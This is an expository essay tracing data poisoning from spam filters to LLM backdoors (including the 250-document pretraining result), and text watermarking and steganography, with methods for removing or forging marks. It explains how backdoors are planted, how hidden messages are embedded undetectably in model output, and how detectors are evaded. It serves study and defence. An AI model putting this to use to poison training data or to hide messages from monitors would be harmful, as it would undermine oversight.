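Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another with the suspect message added, and compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. It repeats this five times and rejects the message if adding it causes too many extra mistakes on average. In a small experiment, RONI caught every dictionary attack message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

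RONI failed against a focused attack, which targets one expected message, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. RONI couldn't measure that harm because the target message had not arrived yet and the test messages included nothing like it.

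In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) pointed out that the dictionary attack closely resembled one that he, Henry Stern and Michael Shepherd had described in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) had already summarised their report. In one of the report's tests, adding common words to spam cut the share of blocked messages that really were spam from 84% to 67%. Nelson and colleagues don't cite the 2004 report, so this looks like a rediscovery within the security literature.

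Mason added that he had seen no spammer use the attack in the four years since, and suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from one message. Graham-Cumming had also judged poisoning real but "either impractical or defeatable". He had tried diluting the filter's record of spam with messages that each held one random word, and needed 341,700 of them, about 97% of all the mail, to get 101 spam messages through. The dictionary attack did far more damage with 1%, so the attacker's share of the data is a poor guide to the damage unless the content is also known.

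The network monitor used principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and it raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. The attacker added irregular traffic along one route for a week, so PCA treated large swings there as normal. A later attack that flooded the same route was then less likely to set off an alarm. In a slower version, the attacker increased the extra traffic by 5% a week, and after three weeks had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Rubinstein's group later replaced PCA with a method that limits the influence of extreme values, and the new monitor resisted the attacks better.

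### Backdoors and Thompson's compiler

Poisoning reached the machine learning conferences partly through the same people. Blaine Nelson, the first author of the spam study, co-wrote *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), which computes the most harmful training example instead of designing it by hand. If *D* is the honest training data and *V* a set of test examples, the attacker looks for the example *x* that maximises

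*error on V after training on D and x*.

The attack follows a gradient, much as evasion attacks do, but must account for how the trained classifier changes as *x* moves. The paper says that earlier researchers had studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods", a claim that overlooks Nelson's own work on spam.

RONI measures almost exactly the quantity that this attacker maximises, so examples that do more general harm are easier to catch. An attacker who plants a backdoor, however, wants the error on *V* to stay the same. In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a neural network or downloads a finished one. They trained a network to classify American road signs correctly, except that it labelled a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. When they retrained the network on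 Swedish signs, the sticker still lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described a similar problem with software in 1984. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second rule: whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself, it inserted both rules into that version. He could then delete the rules from the source code, and every later compiler built with the altered one would still contain them.

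Both backdoors leave ordinary behaviour unchanged and survive an attempt to rebuild the product. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and the same is true of a network that someone else has trained. But his method doesn't show how to put a backdoor into a network, so *BadNets* did more than restate his work. Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of an earlier system, but he could not identify the report when he wrote his lecture.

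Programmers later found a way to check a compiler for a backdoor. They compile its source code with an independent compiler, use the result to compile the source code again, and compare the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. This works because a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input. Two training runs on the same data usually produce different parameters, so a difference between two neural networks isn't evidence of tampering. Even if the networks matched exactly, both could contain a backdoor that came from the training data.

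### Poison on the open web

*BadNets* needed a dishonest supplier, but some systems learn from material that anyone can publish. Search engines ran into this problem first. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treats links as votes and gives more weight to votes from highly ranked pages. The score of a page *p* is

*r(p) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ r(q)/L(q)*,

where the sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*, *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*, *N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is usually 0.85. A page that nobody links to still scores 0.15/*N*. In a link farm, someone creates many such pages and points them all at one site. A thousand pages with one link each add 1,000 × 0.85 × 0.15/*N*, or 127.5/*N*, to the site's score. The average page scores about 1/*N*, so the site ends up with roughly 128 times the average however large the web is.

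In 2004, researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank as a defence. People check a small set of sites by hand, and trust spreads along the links from those sites. A link farm gains little because trusted sites rarely link to it.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the training data of large models could be manipulated in a similar way. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the listed domains had expired. Anyone who bought an expired domain could choose what later users of the dataset would download from it. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets, or about 40,000 images in the smaller one. They also found that the copies of Wikipedia used for training are made at predictable times, so an attacker can time a false edit to be copied before an editor removes it.

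Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report Carlini's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. They equate this with 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection of training text. The 0.27% figure seems too high, because it implies that Wikipedia makes up about 4% of Dolma. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma's latest version, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), although its share of the text may differ.

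### Why 250 documents can be enough

Until 2025, most experiments on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them seemed to require more poisoned text. Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish.

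The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens (pieces of words), or 420,000 in total. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens, so the poison made up 0.0035% of its data. The largest normally trained on 260 billion, so the share was 0.00016%. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.0035% of the largest model's data too, that would have taken about 5,400 documents. Poisoning 0.1% would have taken about 155,000.

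The likely reason is that a backdoor has almost no honest evidence to compete with. Suppose *n* honest documents and *m* planted ones show the model how to respond to some phrase. The planted share of the relevant evidence is

*m/(n + m)*.

An attacker who uses a common phrase as the trigger has to keep adding documents as the training set grows, because more clean documents will contain the phrase. If no clean document contains the trigger, every document that does is the attacker's, whatever the size of the training set. The attacker then needs only enough repetitions for the model to learn the link, which Souly and colleagues suspect takes a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. Uncommon words made SpamBayes vulnerable in a similar way.

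The finding is consistent with Kearns and Li's theorem, which concerns the average error on naturally occurring inputs. The trigger almost never occurs naturally, so a model with a backdoor can still have a very low average error before the attacker supplies the trigger.

The attacker's share still matters for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text when larger shares of their training data were corrupt. The loss roughly followed a power law,

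*loss ≈ Cεᵃ*,

where *ε* is the corrupt share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They proved that under smooth mathematical conditions *a* would normally be 2, so that halving the share would cut the loss to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to the importance of rare examples.

Two further experiments support the near-constant result. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The same was true when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviour may take more documents. The largest model they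 tested was also much smaller than today's leading ones. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Getting 250 documents into a training collection isn't easy either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that an attacker who relied on website comments would have to post on between 100,000 and 1 million pages, because most comments never reach the final collection. According to the paper, automated posting makes this feasible, and quality filters do not seem to single out the planted text.

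The finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned samples appears to be new. Nelson and colleagues had used training sets of 2,000 and 10,000 messages, but they tested the same percentages on both and did not examine whether a fixed number of poisoned messages would work at either size. The older work still contained useful hints, such as the way rare words amplified an attack. Souly and colleagues cite none of the worm, spam or network studies, and the oldest work on poisoning in their reference list dates from 2017.

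### Which defences carried over

Machine learning researchers knowingly adopted some of the older defences. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks* traces one defence, removing suspicious examples before training, to a 2008 paper by Gabriela Cretu and colleagues, and another, using methods that tolerate such examples, to work from 2004. Both are much harder to use on the training text of a large language model.

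RONI tests each example by training with and without it. If the documents in a collection of 260 billion tokens were as long as Souly's poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and nobody can train a language model that many times. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't be enough, because the test examples would have to include the trigger. RONI missed the focused attack on the spam filter for the same reason. The best defence against worms, running a sample to see whether it breaks in, wouldn't work here either, because a poisoned document does nothing until a model is trained on it.

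Simpler screening catches only crude attacks. Mason's suggested limit on the number of words per message would have weakened the dictionary attack, which relied on enormous messages, but it would do little against 250 documents of ordinary length.

Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, limits how far a few extreme values can shift a result. If nine sensors report 10 and a tenth reports 1,000, the mean is 109 but the median is still 10. Such methods suit network traffic, where an attacker has to add volume to have an effect. But a poisoned document need not be extreme in any measurable way, and a language model has to learn many facts from a handful of documents. Halder and colleagues analyse the conflict between resisting poison and learning from rare examples, using a simplified model that caps the influence of each example. Lowering the cap reduces the poison's influence but also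 discards information from rare honest examples.

Regular retraining worked well for spam filters. Graham-Cumming cites a 2005 study by Lowd and Meek in which retraining stopped every attack they tried, even when the new training data was also poisoned. For language models, the evidence is mixed. In Souly's experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoor from the first stage of training survived later stages on clean data, more strongly in larger models, and that ordinary tests did not detect it.

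Records of where data came from carried over best to machine learning, but they solve only part of the problem. A dataset's publisher can attach a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, to each address in the dataset. If the new owner of an expired domain swaps the image, the code no longer matches and the user can discard the file. Harmless changes such as resizing also break the match, so users lose some good data. Hashes also can't detect pages that were poisoned before the publisher recorded them. To catch those, the publisher has to judge the source, as TrustRank did with its hand-checked sites, but a model trained only on vetted sites would have far less text to learn from.

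Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before training, and the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. A developer who discovers a trigger can easily search the whole collection for it, so it is important to develop methods for finding unknown triggers in a model.

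## Placing and detecting hidden marks in media and generated text

A watermark is part of the picture, recording or text itself, so it can survive compression and copying, whereas a cryptographic hash no longer identifies a file once someone changes it. Film and music companies wanted watermarks in the 1990s to trace pirated copies. AI companies now use them to recognise their own models' output.

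Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, counted 2 publications on digital watermarks in 1992 and 103 in 1998. Some early methods hid the mark in the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. Changing that digit alters the brightness by one level out of 256, which nobody can see. But this also means anyone can erase the mark without visibly changing the image, by replacing those digits with random values.

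### Spread-spectrum watermarks

Cox, Kilian and colleagues proposed a sturdier method in *A secure, robust watermark for multimedia* (1996), and their longer 1997 paper became the usual reference. They put the mark in the parts of an image that matter most to a viewer, so an attacker who destroys the mark also ruins the picture. Their patent, *Secure spread spectrum watermarking for multimedia data*, explains the idea by analogy with radio. A spread-spectrum transmitter spreads its signal over so many frequencies that the energy in any one of them is too small to notice, but a receiver that has the pattern can add the pieces back together. In watermarking, the picture takes the place of the radio channel, and any attempt to remove the mark is treated as noise.

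The owner first draws about 1,000 random numbers *xᵢ* from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and keeps them secret. A program then converts the image into a mix of coarse and fine patterns, as JPEG compression does, and picks the 1,000 strongest coefficients apart from the one for average brightness. It changes each coefficient *vᵢ* to

*vᵢ′ = vᵢ(1 + αxᵢ)*,

where *α* sets the strength of the mark and might be 0.1. A coefficient of 200 with a secret number of 0.7 becomes 214, and a coefficient of 150 with a secret number of −1.2 becomes 132. The program then converts the coefficients back into an image.

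To test a suspect copy, the owner compares it with the original and solves the same equation for each secret number. This gives estimates *xᵢ\**, which the detector combines into a score:

*S = Σ xᵢxᵢ\* / √(Σ xᵢ\*²)*.

If the copy has no mark, the positive and negative products mostly cancel, and *S* behaves like a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the mark is intact, *S* is about √1000, or 31.6. An owner who sets the threshold at 6 will wrongly flag an unmarked image about once in a billion tests.

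Now suppose copying has added noise to every coefficient, three times as strong as the mark. Each estimate has the right sign only about 60% of the time, so one coefficient is almost no evidence of the mark. But the score over all 1,000 is still about 10, well above the threshold.

According to the patent, the mark survived JPEG compression at a quality setting of 5%, while an earlier method was reliable only down to about 50%. The inventors made this comparison themselves, and their detector had access to the original image.

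Watermarking researchers also adopted Kerckhoffs's principle early. Petitcolas and colleagues argued that the principle mattered especially for marks used as evidence, since a court case would make the method public. In *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals* (2003), Kirovski and Malvar assumed an attacker who knew everything about their system except the secret pattern.

### Capacity, visibility and robustness

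A designer wants a mark that carries a lot of information, that nobody notices and that survives damage. Each of these comes at the expense of the others. If the mark occupies *N* coefficients and the noise is *r* times as strong as the mark, the score is roughly

*S ≈ √(N/(1 + r²))*.

Suppose the owner halves the mark's strength to make it less visible. The same noise is now six times as strong as the mark, and the score over 1,000 coefficients falls from 10 to 5.2, below the threshold. Getting back to 10 would take 3,700 coefficients, and the additional ones would be weaker and easier to damage.

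Increasing capacity similarly makes each mark harder to detect. If the owner divides the 1,000 coefficients among ten separate marks at the original strength, each mark scores only about 3.2.

Text offers much less room for a hidden mark than an image does. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values that can all change slightly, but a sentence has perhaps twenty words, and changing one of them can change what it means.

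### Watermarks in sentence structure

Some early marks for documents changed the spacing of lines and words or the shapes of letters. Retyping a document removes these marks because they depend on its appearance. Topkara, Taskiran and Delp, in *Natural Language Watermarking*, distinguish them from marks in the language itself.

In *Natural Language Watermarking* (2001), Atallah, Raskin and colleagues hide the mark in the grammar of sentences. Their program represents a sentence as a tree of phrases and converts the tree into numbers. Each number stands for a bit, which depends on whether the number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by a large secret prime. With the prime 7, for example, the nonzero remainders of squares are 1, 2 and 4, so these remainders could stand for 1, while remainders of 3, 5 and 6 stand for 0. If a sentence gives the wrong bits, the program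 rewrites it, perhaps by moving a phrase, until it gives the right ones. A reader who has the prime can check the text for the mark without seeing the original.

An unmarked text matches a mark of *w* bits with probability 2⁻ʷ, so a 15-bit mark has a false alarm rate of about 1 in 33,000. The paper claimed that even translation could not damage the mark, which is hard to believe because the mark is in the text's syntax.

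The next version used the meaning of sentences. Atallah (2002), in *Natural Language Watermarking and Tamperproofing*, reports that this raised capacity and halved the number of sentences the program had to change. Capacity remained a problem. Topkara, Topkara and Atallah (2006), in *Words are Not Enough*, still worked with messages of about one bit per sentence of text. The programs of the time also analyzed language too poorly to rewrite it well.

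### A favoured half of the vocabulary

Language models made the problem more urgent but also easier to solve. Detectors can look for accidental signs of machine writing, but they rarely get their error rates below 1 in 1,000, according to *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI output (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was too inaccurate.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a deliberate mark to the text as the model generates it. Before each token, a program combines a secret key with the previous token and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the split changes with the previous token. The program then adds a constant *δ* to the model's score for every green token, and the model draws its next token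 as usual.

With *δ* = 2, this multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of 50%, and only "large" is green, the probability of "large" rises to 88%. But a red token with a probability of 99.9% keeps a probability of at least 99.3%. A simpler version banned red tokens altogether, so the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" was red.

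The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If *G* of the *T* tokens are green, and the green list holds a share *γ* of the vocabulary, the score is

*z = (G − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ))*.

Take a text of 200 tokens with half the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without the key would be expected to use 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the text has 130, then

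*z = (130 − 100)/7.07 = 4.24*.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector reports a watermark when a text's score exceeds 4, which would happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A given share of green tokens is weaker evidence in a shorter text. In an unmarked text of 20 tokens, 13 or more are green by chance about 13% of the time.

This is nearly the same calculation as the one for images. If each green token counts as +1 and each red token as −1, the score is the sum divided by √*T*, or (130 − 70)/√200, which is again 4.24. The image detector also adds up many small agreements with a secret pattern and divides the total by the size that chance would produce. In the noisy image above, about 602 of the 1,000 estimates would have the right sign. A detector that only counted signs, as the text detector counts green tokens, would score about 6.5. The image detector's score of 10 is higher because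 it also uses the size of each estimate.

In tests on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, an average of 159.5 tokens per text were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of the misses were predictable passages. In one, the model reproduced a sports report almost word for word, which left almost no choice of words for placing a mark.

The false alarm rate is calculated as if each token had an independent chance of being green. But if "Obama" is green after "Barack", an unmarked article that repeats the name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair once. Fernandez (2025) developed tests with more reliable false alarm rates in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*.

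### SynthID-Text

Adding *δ* makes some words appear more often than they normally would in the model's output. SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, can avoid this on average by running a tournament among words sampled from the model.

In a one-round tournament, the model draws two candidates for the next token from its ordinary probabilities. A keyed function assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1 based on that candidate and the few tokens before it. The candidate with the higher number wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

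Suppose the model gives "large" a probability *p* and "big" the rest. If only "large" has a 1, it wins unless both draws are "big", so its probability is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If only "big" has a 1, "large" wins only when both draws are "large", with probability *p*². The two cases are equally likely, and their average is

*½[1 − (1 − p)² + p²] = p*.

When both words have the same number, the probability is also *p*. Over many keys, the model therefore uses each word exactly as often as before. But winners have a 1 more often than words in unmarked text, where the rate is 50%. The rate is 62.5% when two words are equally likely, but only 50.5% when the model is 99% sure of one word.

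The real system uses about 30 rounds, each with its own keyed function, and the detector averages the numbers over all rounds and tokens. A 30-round tournament would need more than a billion entrants, so the program calculates the final probabilities directly instead of drawing candidates. In a test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, Google found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

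### Undetectable watermarks and steganography

With a single key, SynthID-Text still favours the same words whenever the same few tokens come before them. Someone might notice this by sending the model the same prompt thousands of times. The green list is easier to notice because, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) points out, it changes the model's probabilities.

In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proposed a stricter standard, undetectability. A watermark meets it if nobody without the key can tell the marked model from the unmarked one with more than a negligible advantage, even after as many queries as a realistic computing budget allows.

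Their method treats text as a string of bits. To write a bit that should be 1 with probability *p*, a computer normally draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and writes 1 if *u* is at most *p*. The watermark takes *u* from a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The detector recomputes each *u* and adds

*ln(1/u)* if the bit is 1, or *ln(1/(1 − u))* if it is 0.

The detection score averages 1 per bit for unmarked text and *1 + H(p)* for marked text, where *H(p)* is the entropy of the bit, a measure of how unpredictable it was. For a marked bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average is 1.69. For a completely predictable bit, it is 1, the same as for unmarked text, so the mark can't be detected from that bit.

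The keyed function must never receive the same input twice, or its outputs will repeat and reveal a pattern. The model therefore begins with an unmarked opening, making truly random choices until the text is unpredictable enough to be practically unique. The function then uses this opening as part of its input.

Researchers in steganography, the practice of hiding the fact that a message exists, had already faced this problem. Petitcolas and colleagues suggested in 1999 that a steganographic system is secure if an opponent who understands it but lacks the key finds no evidence of a hidden message. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn turned this into a formal cryptographic definition, under which a system is secure if an attacker who sees either ordinary messages or ones with hidden content cannot tell which. Christ and colleagues apply essentially the same test to a model's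 output.

One of the 2002 constructions also closely resembles SynthID-Text. The sender draws an innocent message and applies a keyed function that gives 0 or 1. If the result matches the next secret bit, the sender uses the message. Otherwise, the sender draws a second message and uses it regardless of its result. When there are two equally likely messages to draw from, the result matches 62.5% of the time, and an error-correcting code corrects the mismatches. If the secret bit is always 1 and the messages are single tokens, this procedure gives the same probabilities as a one-round SynthID-Text tournament.

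Hopper's scheme and text watermarking differ in how they avoid repeated inputs. Hopper's sender and receiver share a counter that goes up with every message. A watermark detector may receive only one paragraph, with no way to determine the counter's value. SynthID-Text instead uses the preceding tokens, which can repeat, while Christ and colleagues use the text's random opening.

The older method also needed a source of innocent messages to draw from, and in 2002 no program could write convincing English on demand. Language models later could, and a steganographic system called Meteor used them as its source in 2021. Meteor's receiver needed the same model as the sender, whereas a watermark detector does not need the model.

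### Which ideas were old

Kirchenbauer and colleagues knowingly reused early work on marking text. They cite Atallah's 2001 and 2003 papers as posing a similar problem with similar requirements. They also describe a 2017 method by Tina Fang and colleagues for hiding a message in generated text. It randomly splits a language model's vocabulary into parts that stand for different bits, and lets the model write only tokens from the part that matches the next bits of the message. The green list method also splits the vocabulary at random, but it makes the model favor one part instead of banning the rest, and it doesn't encode a message.

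They cite neither Cox nor Hopper, but they do cite Meteor, which adapts older steganography, and the 1999 survey by Petitcolas and colleagues. They also remark that marks are easier to place in images and sound than in text. So they knew that the older field existed and thought its methods did not suit text. Both detectors add up agreements with a secret pattern, but that is standard statistics, which Cox had borrowed from radio. The similarity between the detectors is therefore weak evidence of rediscovery.

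In 2024, Christ and Gunn made the link to steganography explicit by using a new kind of error-correcting code to build both undetectable watermarks and a steganographic system that tolerates errors.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, openly took mathematical limits from work on fingerprints published in 2005 and 2008. They asked how much text a company needs to identify which of its *N* users generated a passage. For watermarks that leave the model's overall probabilities intact, the answer is about

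*(log N + log(1/δ))/h* tokens,

where *h* is the average entropy per token and *δ* (a different quantity from the green-list bonus) limits the risk of naming an innocent user. With a million users, a *δ* of 1 in 1,000 and 2 bits of entropy per token, this comes to about 15 tokens. That is an ideal figure, since the formula is a limit for large numbers of users and the method behind it requires text that nobody has edited.

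### Marking during generation

Cox and Atallah added marks to pictures and sentences that already existed, so they had to alter them. The operator of a language model can add the mark while the model generates the text. At most points the model has several acceptable ways to continue, and the operator can use a secret key to choose among them. This need not make the text any worse, and there is no unmarked original for an attacker to find.

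In *SoK*, another survey, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024) also treat marking during generation as the main difference from traditional watermarks. But the idea is older than large language models. In 2011 Ashish Venugopal and colleagues marked the output of a machine translation system by choosing, from several good translations, one whose hash contained more ones than usual. The detector counted the ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite this paper, though only in a list of rule-based methods. By 2023 the operator could make such a choice at every token, using the model's own probabilities, so a single short passage could hold enough evidence to detect the mark.

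Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A watermarking method called Tree-Ring places a ring-shaped pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise. The detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the ring.

### Deployment in 2026

Older kinds of watermark are in routine use. Fernandez mentions news photographs, video on demand and cinema screenings. In cinemas, the mark can identify the theatre where someone filmed the screen.

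Companies use watermarks more widely in generated images, sound and video than in generated text. SynthID-Text is the main exception. Google has used it in Gemini and released the code in 2024. OpenAI said that year that it had built a text watermark but was still deciding whether to release it.

Legislators have also begun to require marks. According to Zhao and colleagues, California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to take effect in 2026, requires hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, but not text, and public tools to detect them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content, including text, in a machine-readable format. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026.

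Li and colleagues object that such laws assume a mark is an object that someone can extract. A green-list watermark shows only in the total number of green-list tokens in a text. No particular token is the mark, because the model could plausibly have written each one anyway. A court or regulator would therefore have to accept a probability as evidence. Whoever runs the model also has to add the mark, and a person who downloads an open model can leave that step out.

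## Removing, forging and disputing marks

People who can't get unmarked output can still try to remove the mark. In 1998 Petitcolas and colleagues attacked as many kinds of watermark as they could. They hoped the field would develop as cryptography had, through repeated rounds of design and attack. Most of the marks failed after changes too small to notice.

Their simplest attack, called jitter, works on sound recordings. A program cuts a recording into chunks of 500 samples (a CD holds 44,100 samples for each second of sound), deletes or duplicates one sample at random in each chunk, and rejoins the chunks. After some filtering, listeners could hardly hear a difference, even in classical music. A simple spread-spectrum detector multiplies each sample by its own secret number and adds up the results. After one deletion, it multiplies every later sample by a neighbour's number, and the products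 cancel as they would in an unmarked recording. Later changes sometimes realign the samples with their numbers, but after 100 chunks they are typically about ten samples out of step. Spread-spectrum marks can survive noise several times stronger than themselves, but simple versions fail after timing errors like these.

Many image marks survived rotation, resizing or compression alone but not in combination. Petitcolas and colleagues therefore wrote StirMark, a program that imitates printing a picture and scanning it again. It slightly stretches, shifts, rotates and bends the image, adds a small error to every pixel and compresses the result. They tested it on Cox and colleagues' method with the recommended settings, and the similarity score fell from 21.08 to 3.74, well below the detection threshold.

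A score of 3.74 is still some evidence of a mark, since an unmarked image would score that high only about once in 11,000 tests. It might persuade an owner with a single suspect picture, but a company that scans millions would get too many false matches for it to be useful. Petitcolas and colleagues proposed that a marking tool should count as too easy to break if its marks did not survive StirMark's default settings, which ruled out most commercial products.

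Designers can prepare for particular distortions, and two researchers had already suggested a mathematical transform to handle rotation and scaling. But an attacker who knows the design can choose a distortion it doesn't cover. Petitcolas and colleagues left open whether any mark could withstand this.

Another of their attacks leaves every pixel unchanged. A company had built a program that downloaded pictures from the web and checked them for marks. A pirate can evade it by cutting a picture into small pieces and placing them side by side on a web page. The browser displays the whole picture as before, but the program downloads only pieces too small to hold a readable mark. To detect the copy, the program would have to draw the page as a browser does and then look for pictures in the result.

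In 1997 the recording industry asked for a mark that carried 20 bits per second, survived a long list of distortions, and could not be removed by any other means without ruining the sound. Petitcolas and colleagues thought any mark that robust would carry far less information. They concluded that there was no single "marking problem" and probably no general solution. A company that monitors radio broadcasts, for example, needs a mark that survives only ordinary interference, because nobody is trying to remove it. Petitcolas and colleagues still expected workable marks for most realistic purposes.

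### Two people with an original

A pirate can also dispute who owns a picture while leaving the owner's mark in place. Scott Craver, Nasir Memon and colleagues described how, and Petitcolas and colleagues summarise the method. Write *d* for the owner's original picture and *w* for her mark, so that she publishes *d + w*. The pirate makes up a mark of his own, *w′*, and subtracts it from the published picture. He presents the result,

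*d′ = d + w − w′*,

as his original.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the owner's original and her mark adds 3, so the published value is 103. If the pirate's mark is −2 at that pixel, he subtracts it from 103 to get 105 for his fake "original". Adding his mark to 105 gives 103, as if he had marked and published the picture himself.

The owner can produce her own original, but this doesn't settle the dispute. Subtracting the pirate's original, *d′*, from hers, *d*, leaves *w′ − w*, which contains his mark, so he can claim that her original is an altered copy of his. She can find her mark in his original in the same way. Neither can show whose mark came first, because adding two marks gives the same result in either order.

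Craver and Memon's group wanted marking methods that nobody could run backwards, even approximately. One way is to compute the mark from a hash of the original. The pirate would then need his fake original to compute the mark, but he would also need the mark to produce the fake original. Petitcolas and colleagues concluded instead that a mark needs a larger system around it, such as one where a notary records who registered what and when.

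The same advice applies to marks in generated text. An unmarked 200-token text will score above 4 on the green-list test under about 3 keys in 100,000. Someone who tries 30,000 keys can therefore expect to find one that makes a given human-written text appear marked. A key is good evidence only if its owner can show that it existed before the text.

### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, invited the public to break six technologies in about three weeks. Four were watermarks, apparently intended to let players reject songs that someone had compressed. For each watermark, SDMI supplied one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. Entrants had to remove the mark from the second song without changing how it sounded. They could submit attempts to an online oracle, but SDMI didn't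 explain how the marks worked.

Craver, McGregor and colleagues, in *Reading Between the Lines*, describe how a team from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four watermarks.

| Technology | What the team found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A, watermark | Pairs of faint echoes, with delays that changed 50 times a second | Mark removed |
| B, watermark | Narrow gaps at certain pitches | Mark removed |
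| C, watermark | Short bursts of sound at one pitch | Mark removed |
| F, watermark | Little about the design, but slight changes in timing defeated it | Mark removed |
| D, a check meant to keep songs with their original CD | A code of only 16 bits, repeated five times | Incomplete, because SDMI's oracle didn't work |
| E, a stricter version of D | Nothing, because SDMI supplied no music | Not attempted |

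The team removed mark A before they understood it, by measuring how the mark had changed the first song and reversing that change in the other. They then learned enough from studying the echoes to search for a patent, and found a public one that appeared to describe the method SDMI had kept secret. The attack on F was similar to jitter. It sped the song up and slowed it down slightly, never moving a sound by more than about 0.6 milliseconds.

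Craver and colleagues acknowledge a dispute over whether their changes were audible. The altered versions of watermark C passed SDMI's listening test, and the team was confident it could refine the other attacks with more time and more music. The challenge was also narrower than the real problem, because its rules gave no credit for an attack that a pirate could have used. The marks seemed to include a fragile part that compression would damage, and a pirate could have repaired that part and left the rest alone.

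SDMI offered a small payment to successful entrants who agreed never to discuss their findings. The team, which included Edward Felten of Princeton, turned the money down in order to publish. Reviewers recommended the paper for a workshop on information hiding in April 2001, but the team withdrew it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a statement he read to the workshop instead, Felten (2001) explained that the team had been threatened with a lawsuit by the Recording Industry Association of America, the SDMI Foundation and the Verance Corporation, which owned the company that held the patent. The workshop's organisers and the employers of both groups were also threatened. The paper became public later.

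### Rewriting marked text

Jitter has little effect on a green-list watermark. Each list depends on the preceding token, not on position in the text, so an extra word at the beginning doesn't misalign the rest. But replacing a token spoils the evidence from the next one as well.

In the earlier example, 130 of 200 tokens were green and the score was 4.24. Suppose someone rewrites the text and only 115 tokens are now green. The score falls to

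*z = (115 − 100)/7.07 = 2.12*.

About one unmarked text in 60 scores that high, so a detector with a threshold of 4 no longer reports a mark.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate the effect of an editor who doesn't know the key and replaces each token with probability *δ*. If the evidence from a token depends on that token and the *h* before it, the share of the evidence that survives is

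*(1 − δ)^(h + 1)*.

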